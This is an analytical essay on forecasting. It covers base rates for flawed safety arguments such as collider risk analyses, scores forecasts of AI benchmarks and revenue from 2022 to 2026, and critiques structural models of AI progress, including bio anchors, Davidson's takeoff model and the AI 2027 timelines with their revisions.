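NASA's managers could have used this formula. Even if they had been 90% sure of their estimate of 1 in 100,000, they could have allowed a 10% chance that the Shuttle was about as risky as other rockets, at 1 in 50 per flight. That alone would have raised their estimate to about 1 in 500.

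Ord and colleagues use a base rate to judge how often arguments fail. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Retractions miss many errors, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Long arguments also have more steps that could be wrong. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York, took about 30 steps to reach a risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

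That accelerator had been running for five years when two researchers found a flaw in its safety case. The safety case had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but any observer would find that their own planet had survived, however dangerous the collisions were. The researchers' corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

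The method's weak point is its estimate of the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. In the example above, lowering that estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million cuts the total risk from about one in a million to two in a billion. There is no record of destroyed planets to base the estimate on, and Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what value to use. They put the burden of proof on the people running the experiment. For the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they had seen no argument for a figure that low. A physicist could reply that most flaws in a safety argument don't make the world any more dangerous, as with the reaction missing from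 the 1946 report.

Critics worry that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since no argument that this is safe is certain either. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible way for the drop to cause a catastrophe, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper and find that even if the paper has a 90% chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

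Rechecking a calculation does little to reveal a mechanism it left out. Independent arguments help more, because all of them would have to fail to leave the conclusion unsupported. The main study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that they would evaporate. If they did not, it said, they would probably keep their electric charge, which would make similar black holes from cosmic rays easier to stop. It also argued that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Together, these arguments are much stronger than one long calculation, but they still don't justify a figure like the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) attributes to one of the study's authors.

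The correction matters only for extreme probabilities. Adding one in 100,000 to a risk of 10% changes almost nothing, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The argument counts against anyone who claims to have shown that the risk is one in a million or that disaster is almost certain.

### How far the cases can be trusted

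Most of the bad estimates came from models that left something out, such as the behaviour of lithium-7 or of operators with poor instruments. A base rate can account for such factors even if nobody has thought of them, as Flyvbjerg's uplifts do. Rockets had failed for many reasons, and their failure record was a better guide to the Shuttle's risk than the managers' confidence. But the causes behind a base rate must also apply to the new case, and they did not carry over from Mike to Bravo.

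The estimates also came from different people, which makes the methods harder to compare. NASA's managers wanted to keep flying, and the Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and wanted to reassure the public about it. A base rate is harder to skew than an engineering model, although NASA's managers dismissed theirs by declaring that it didn't apply.

These cases are also well known because something went badly wrong or could have, so we can't use them to estimate how often engineering models fail. Mike's yield was within 4% of the prediction, and far fewer people have heard of it than of Bravo. The 19 launchers and the 50 technologies are fairer samples because they include both successes and failures. But the 50 technologies are probably ones that sold well enough for someone to record their costs, and a forecaster doesn't yet know whether a new invention will sell that well.

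## How accurate have forecasts of AI been so far?

Most forecasts about AI concern future years, but researchers can now score several dozen whose dates have passed. The largest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. It also recruited 89 superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on questions about politics and economics. For four months, participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. They stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

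### The 2022 tournament

By September 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual result on four tests of AI:

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
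| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages are 9.7% and 24.6%. A low probability isn't a mistake in itself, but AI did better than the forecasters expected on all four tests. *AI forecasting two years in* describes an earlier warning. Forecasters hired through the platform Hypermind had predicted scores on MATH and MMLU, and the first results, around the middle of 2022, were at the far upper end of what they had thought likely.

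The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Forecasters who used RAND's pioneer chemical plants as a reference class would at least have had reason to predict a lower number, because many of those plants fell well short of their planned output.

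Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple rules do well on such questions. So this result alone doesn't show that extending trends is a good way to forecast AI.

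### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

One group forecast benchmark results much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. Most of them found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual) and a test of using a computer (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and too high for a test of fixing software faults (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). Those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

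The survey's respondents were less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey. But many respondents also extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, while Epoch AI estimates that revenue grew nearly fivefold.

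In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy who answer new questions roughly every month. The institute also puts questions to superforecasters, and in a wave published in February 2026 it asked when AI would outperform them on a forecasting benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objected that the institute's summary made their answers sound more bullish than the full report did.

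Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel before its public launch, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

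| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that the best model completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
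| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

Todd expected faster AI progress than most of the panel did on the first two measures, so the typical panelist's forecast missed by more than his. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030.

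The forecasts were furthest off on research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Even *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast progress, underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the leading company had revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But overall, events moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which Todd counts among the best results of any forecast. The AI Futures Project has since revised its dates.

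Todd's comparison covers one short period in which progress sped up, and anyone who failed to predict the speed-up would have made forecasts that were too low on nearly every test. The misses are therefore closer to one large error than to a dozen independent ones.

### Which base rates did the forecasters use?

In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) collected the written reasons that the tournament's teams had to give for their forecasts. One team attributed its disagreements mainly to which period of the past its members relied on. Some extrapolated from the progress of the previous year or two. Others considered the previous 75 years or so, during which people had made optimistic predictions about AI and had often failed to foresee the obstacles. Several teams cited this record of failed predictions as a reason to forecast later dates.

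Other participants used a more recent record and concluded the opposite, that AI researchers had lately been reaching milestones sooner than expected. One team also quoted Davidson's estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. The superforecasters' final median date for an AI system that could pass a long, adversarial Turing test and three other tests was 2060. The median among the nine AI experts who answered was 2046.

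These reasons concern advanced AI and its dangers, so they are only indirect evidence of how the same people forecast scores on MATH, but they do suggest what went wrong. A record of failed predictions is a fair reason to discount a claim that AGI is ten years away, but it contains no information about how fast scores rise on a test that several well-funded laboratories are working to beat. Earlier AI tests would have been a closer reference class for that question, and Hypermind forecasters had just underestimated progress on two of them.

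So the misses are evidence against one reference class that forecasters applied to the wrong question, more than against reference classes in general, since the better class also consisted of past cases. The better class is easier to identify in 2026 than it was in 2022, when a sensible person could have argued that a few years of fast progress were a poor sample of a field with a 75-year history of disappointments.

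Past errors could also be used to correct the next AI forecast, as Flyvbjerg does when he adds an uplift to budgets. This is harder for AI because forecasts have erred in both directions, whereas transport planners have been too optimistic for 70 years. AI forecasts from the 1960s expected progress much too early, and those from the 2020s have mostly expected it too late. Even in 2025, the same forecasters underestimated the cybersecurity score and overestimated the software-fault score. An uplift based on the last few years would work only while forecasts keep underestimating progress by about the same amount.

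### Extrapolating AI's own trends

Forecasters could instead have ignored other cases and continued AI's own trend. A popular one comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes four times out of five. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, then

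later horizon = present horizon × 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time in months)

Three hours in April 2026 grows to six hours by December if it doubles every eight months, 12 hours if it doubles every four months, and just under five hours if it doubles every year. Todd had forecast about six hours, with a range of roughly five to nine, and in October this looked on track.

The forecaster has to choose which past period to use when measuring the doubling time. Todd attributes his low forecasts largely to this choice. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a pace halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued.

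The choice of scale matters as much. Todd writes that he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who adds two points every six months expects 12% two years later, while someone who doubles the score expects 64%. The doubling must stop before 100%, but by then the test is nearly solved. Some respondents to the 2025 survey made a similar error. Epoch AI found that those who explained their low cybersecurity forecasts often mentioned how hard the test seemed and did not extrapolate its scores.

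However, one tournament team argued that an AI method might improve quickly and then reach its limits, and that nobody can tell during the rapid improvement when it will slow. Processor speeds followed this pattern, stalling in 2004. Extrapolation has predicted AI benchmark results better than the long view since 2022, but it would have predicted processor speeds correctly only until they stalled.

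### From capability to finished products

A model that can do a task doesn't necessarily change how much people produce. Software is the best place to check, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. It repeated the comparison with coding tools that don't use AI, to check that the method wasn't just picking out people who were about to get busy.

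The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. These are the totals for developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

| Output | Compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
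| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. If the two count equally, a standard formula for combining them is

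output = [½ × (code)^(−3) + ½ × (human effort)^(−3)]^(−1/3)

where an elasticity of 0.25 produces the exponent of −3. Set both inputs to 1, and output is 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises to 1.24. With unlimited code, it would still reach only 1.26. The equal weights are just for illustration, but any weights give a ceiling of this kind. It rises only if people put in more effort or AI takes over some of what they do.

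The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in the apps' first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and it excludes software that companies write for their own use.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) finds a much smaller effect, even on the amount of code. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised developers' output of code by 3.6%. The 3.6% is probably so much lower because it is an average that includes light users of AI, while the 180% is for people who also adopted autonomous agents.

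### Do past technologies predict diffusion better?

The software results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, based on the history of electricity, that AI will diffuse slowly. The developers in the study had already adopted AI, so slow adoption can't explain why their releases rose so little. They resemble the factory owners who had bought electric motors but not yet rearranged their buildings. A forecaster who knew only that history could have predicted that AI's gains would stall at the stages where people had to change how they worked.

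The history of electricity is less helpful for predicting how fast AI will diffuse. Customers' spending is one part of diffusion, and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew about sixteenfold between the end of 2024 and July 2026. Forecasters, including those who expected AI to transform the world within a few years, underestimated this growth. They also slightly underestimated the share of work done with AI's help. But respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated how many Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and only about 0.6% did.

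Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This only weakly supports forecasting from past technologies, because nearly everybody made the same prediction. Todd, for example, thought AGI might arrive by 2030 but still expected the economy to carry on mostly as normal for a while. The predictions will differ only over the next several years, when the comparison with electricity still implies slow change but other forecasts imply faster change.

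Past technologies have so far been a better guide to where AI's benefits get delayed than to how quickly people start using and paying for it. They have been least useful for forecasting AI's capabilities. No earlier technology had a time horizon or a FrontierMath score, so forecasters had to rely on AI's own record.

### Short-term accuracy and forecasts of catastrophe

The tournament's organisers hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-run estimates to trust. In 2022 the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's estimates much in four months of discussion. The early scores haven't shown whose estimates to trust so far, as the Forecasting Research Institute found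 correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks.

The experts gave the four AI results higher probabilities than the superforecasters did. If those results were independent, multiplying the probabilities favours the experts by about 65 to 1. If they were really one surprise about the pace of AI, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. In both cases the results are evidence about how fast AI improves, but the two groups also disagreed about how dangerous it would be. In a survey after the tournament that asked participants to assume AGI arrives by 2070, superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% and AI experts put it at 6%. Benchmark scores can lead people to expect AGI sooner, but they leave most of that sixfold gap in place.

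Waiting until 2100 wouldn't do much to show which forecasts of extinction by AI were better. If humanity survives, those who gave a 0.38% chance of extinction will have assigned 99.62% to what happened, and those who gave 3% will have assigned 97%, which favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.03. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The organisers therefore rewarded long-run forecasts partly by how well participants predicted each other's answers, which encourages careful thought but can't correct a mistake that everyone shares.

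The long-run answers also contain an inconsistency. In the same survey, the superforecasters' median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although the second period includes the first. Forecasters who get quick feedback learn to avoid such errors. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned before the tournament that existential risk offers only slow feedback and few short-term events that could stand in for the outcome.

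OpenAI's ratings of its own models' dangers come closer than benchmarks to being a stand-in for catastrophic risk. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast was a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high within the year, and it did rise. Epoch AI thinks that respondents underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. Still, the rating measures what a model could help someone do, while a forecast of catastrophe must also account for whether anyone tries and whether others stop them.

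Better forecasters may not remove the difficulty of forecasting unprecedented AI developments. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He considers it an open problem how far their accuracy falls on less ordinary ones. Anyone can check an election forecast against the result within months, and the systems have many earlier elections to learn from.

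## Can structural models of AI progress do better?

A structural model of AI progress starts from what developers put in, mainly computing and research, and calculates what they get out. Unlike extrapolating a benchmark score, this requires some account of why AI improves. It doesn't require a comparison with an earlier technology that resembled AI.

The earliest of these models compared computers with brains. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, based on the number of operations a brain performs per second. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000 and forecast AGI for the late 2020s.

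### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked how much computation it would take to train an AGI, rather than to run one. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains the calculation. Cotra made several guesses, which she called biological anchors. One was based on a system about as powerful as a human brain, and another on the total computation that all animal brains had done over the course of evolution. She took a weighted average of the guesses and forecast when developers could afford that much computation.

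What they can afford depends on **effective compute**, the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar × growth in software efficiency

Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, roughly what Cotra expected, developers reach that level about 22 years after GPT-3, in 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, they reach it in 12 years. Cotra's full model gave a median of around 2050.

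The 10.7 figure comes from John Crox, who checked Cotra's inputs in 2025 against Epoch AI's data and projections. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation. Her large error was in software efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%.

Her main source was the 44-fold gain in image-recognition software from 2012 to 2019, which Davidson also used in his forecast from past research efforts. That gain implies about 70% a year, but Cotra lowered the figure because researchers could aim directly at an image-recognition score, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards training an AGI. Later research found that the apparent speed of software progress varies about tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements. Image recognition at the 2012 standard had become an easy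 task. So Cotra's structural model went wrong mainly because it used a poor reference class for one of its inputs.

Many critics instead attacked the guesses about brains and evolution. Those guesses mattered little because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist did point out that the software figure rested on very little research, as Cotra had said. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the model used single values for such inputs rather than ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

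### Adding AI's own contribution

Cotra's model left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which Davidson added in 2023. The two main inputs to his takeoff model are the effective compute required for AI that can do every cognitive task and the smaller amount required for AI that can do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, including research tasks. Chips and software then improve faster and investors spend more, so effective compute grows faster still.

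This brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports that, in the model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs to being able to do all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman in less than another year.

The length of that period depends heavily on the gap between the two inputs. If full automation needs 10,000 times the effective compute of 20% automation, closing the gap takes about seven years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year and four if it grows 10.7-fold, not counting any speedup from AI itself. Davidson had to guess the size of the gap because nobody has built a system capable of full automation.

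When Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model, the forecast for AGI moved to 2030. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* makes a similar correction, raising the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year.

Epoch AI's GATE model places this loop inside a model of the whole economy. More computation lets AI do more tasks, which raises economic output, and investors put some of that output into more computation. The model therefore projects economic growth as well as AI progress. Its inputs include how much computation full automation requires and the conditions under which investors fund more of it. Like Cotra's and Davidson's models, it assumes that effective compute determines what AI can do.

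So far, GATE is more useful for studying how these quantities affect each other than for predicting dates. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* says that realistic predictions would require calibrating the model with real-world data. In *GATE review*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed with many of GATE's modelling choices and thought this might be because he read the evidence differently.

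### When does the loop speed up?

Better software speeds up research, but researchers also use up the easy ideas. The balance depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research to date doubles. The arithmetic is simplest if AI does all the research and the amount of hardware stays fixed.

When software efficiency doubles, the same hardware can do research twice as fast. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

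2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

If r is 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much research. AI working twice as fast finishes it in 0.89 times as long, and each later doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is 0.8, the next doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long, so progress continues but slows down.

Small differences in r soon become large differences in dates. Here the first doubling takes six months:

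| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | 5 doublings (32-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 3.6 years | 12 years | 82 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 years | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

If r stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 4.6 years. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall below 1. An r of 1.2 today implies that progress would accelerate at first, but it doesn't determine how far software could improve before progress slowed.

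The result also depends on assuming that research needs only researchers, but AI research also needs hardware for experiments. Suppose a hardware shortage means that doubling software efficiency makes research only 1.6 times as fast. With r at 1.2, each doubling then takes 1.78 ÷ 1.6, or about 1.1 times as long as the last, so progress no longer accelerates.

### Estimating r from past research

Forecasters have to estimate r from fields where both software and research have a record:

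r = time for total research to double ÷ time for software efficiency to double

Cotra's sources and Epoch AI's newer figure give several doubling times for software. The growth of research is harder to pin down, so the table tries two values:

| Past case | Software efficiency doubles every | r if total research doubles every year | r if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end of a range for six fields, from a 2013 review | 36 months | 0.3 | 0.7 |
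| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Mixed integer programming (a type of optimisation), 1996–2017 | 13 months | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Leading AI models, 2020s | 7.6 months | 1.6 | 3.2 |

These rough values differ by a factor of about ten and fall on both sides of 1. Even the value in a single row can fall on either side of 1, depending on what counts as research. If only work on image recognition counts, the total probably grew quickly and r is low. If all AI research counts, r for image recognition would be above 5, because Davidson estimated that this total only roughly doubled in seven years.

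The leading AI models look like the closest reference class for future AI research. But their developers were also buying much more hardware, and some of the software gains probably came from larger experiments that would be impossible with fixed hardware. If so, 1.6 and 3.2 are too high for the calculation, which assumes fixed hardware. An older field may be a better guide to what happens after researchers have found the easy improvements.

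So the structural model still has a reference class problem. The problem is smaller in one respect, because forecasters can debate a measurable quantity such as software efficiency instead of whether AI as a whole resembles electricity or farming. But r is also the input for which a small error can change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

### The *AI 2027* model and titotal's critique

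The AI Futures Project published a different kind of model with its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. The model forecast when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task that the company's best engineer could, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods started from METR's 80% time horizon, then about 15 minutes, and projected its growth until it reached the task length that each forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need to handle. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, set this length at ten years, and another set it at six weeks. The model then moved the date earlier to account for AI speeding up the research.

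The shape of the curve mattered most. In some runs, the horizon doubled at a steady rate. In others, which the forecasters considered about as likely, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months,

time for n doublings = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As n grows, the total time approaches 45 months but never passes it. The arithmetic is the same as for r above 1, because the total time is always limited when each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed fraction.

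*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, argues that the conclusion is largely built into the faster curve. Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, takes about 16 doublings, which take 37 months under the formula. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead takes about 52 doublings and 45 months. An AI that started out 60 billion times worse would therefore reach the goal only eight months later. When a Reddit user tried this in the full model, the most common arrival date was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

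The critique also objects that the model had no range for the 10% or for the starting horizon, and that many other curves fit METR's data. It found that the model reproduced past progress poorly. It also found that one of the published arguments for the faster curve was evidence against it. The forecasters had noted that companies were releasing AI models sooner after training them. If so, older models were released longer after training, and progress between models was slower than their release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove this argument.

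The forecasters accepted part of the criticism. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they attribute the poor fit to the past largely to a bug in how the code calculated the speed-up from AI. Fixing it delayed the median by about nine months. Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few small ones the forecasters made on their own. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

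They still defend the faster curve, and now think they should have given it more than the original 45%. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. For the horizon to become infinite with a finite amount of effective compute, it must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They add that very long tasks mostly require planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can manage a thousand-year project needs few new skills for a two-thousand-year one.

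That is a reasonable argument that the curve bends upward eventually. It doesn't show that the bend begins at 15 minutes, or that each doubling takes 10% less time instead of 2%, so titotal's criticism still stands on that point. At 2%, the limit would be 225 months instead of 45.

### Changing forecasts

The project released a new model in December 2025 and has revised its forecasts several times since. The milestones in the table below differ slightly. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher comes later, when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

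| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median of August 2027 (Lifland's settings) |
| The same model, corrected | Superhuman coder | Median of November 2029 (Lifland's settings) |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Median of late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
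| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all authors) |

The April change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August, the forecasters had also found a partial replacement for time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They assume that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. If the uplift is 1.5 and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, the uplift reaches 5 after a year and a half.

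The project has also graded its own scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

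### The November 2026 update

The largest revision followed METR's investigation of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks on it between August and October 2026. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team reviewed internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

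Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 80% of a doubling, or 2^0.8. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. It is also a bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, since progress depends on computing as well as staff. In August, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% in even the fastest version of the project's model.

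Lifland and colleagues then forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra research speed that comes with each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
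| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming that software progress can accelerate by itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

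The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. Several use data from Anthropic, and METR's report influenced the authors' overall judgement more than any other source. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. If AI were still responsible for 80% of the change, those figures would imply 1.08-fold, 2.3-fold and 1.3-fold speed-ups due to AI. A 1.08-fold speed-up would have given little reason to revise the forecasts.

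Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. It adds that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

The February 2027 date seems the weakest in the table. Keeping only the runs that match the new evidence makes sense if the model's structure is right and just some of its inputs were wrong. But few of its runs predicted the speed-up, and Lifland and colleagues are still trying to find out why. When they also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates became later.

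The case for an early date doesn't depend on the full model, though. Even if the recent pace continues without accelerating further, extrapolating research taste still gives 2027, and METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Returning to the August forecasts would require a large error in METR's estimate or a slowdown that nobody has yet identified.

### What the weather models had

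Weather models succeeded because forecasters knew the equations, could measure the starting state, could check forecasts every day and could express their uncertainty. Models of AI progress are weakest on the equations. Modellers have inferred the relation between effective compute and useful research from only a few years of data, and they can't derive the 10% from anything more basic. That relation may change once AI does most of the research.

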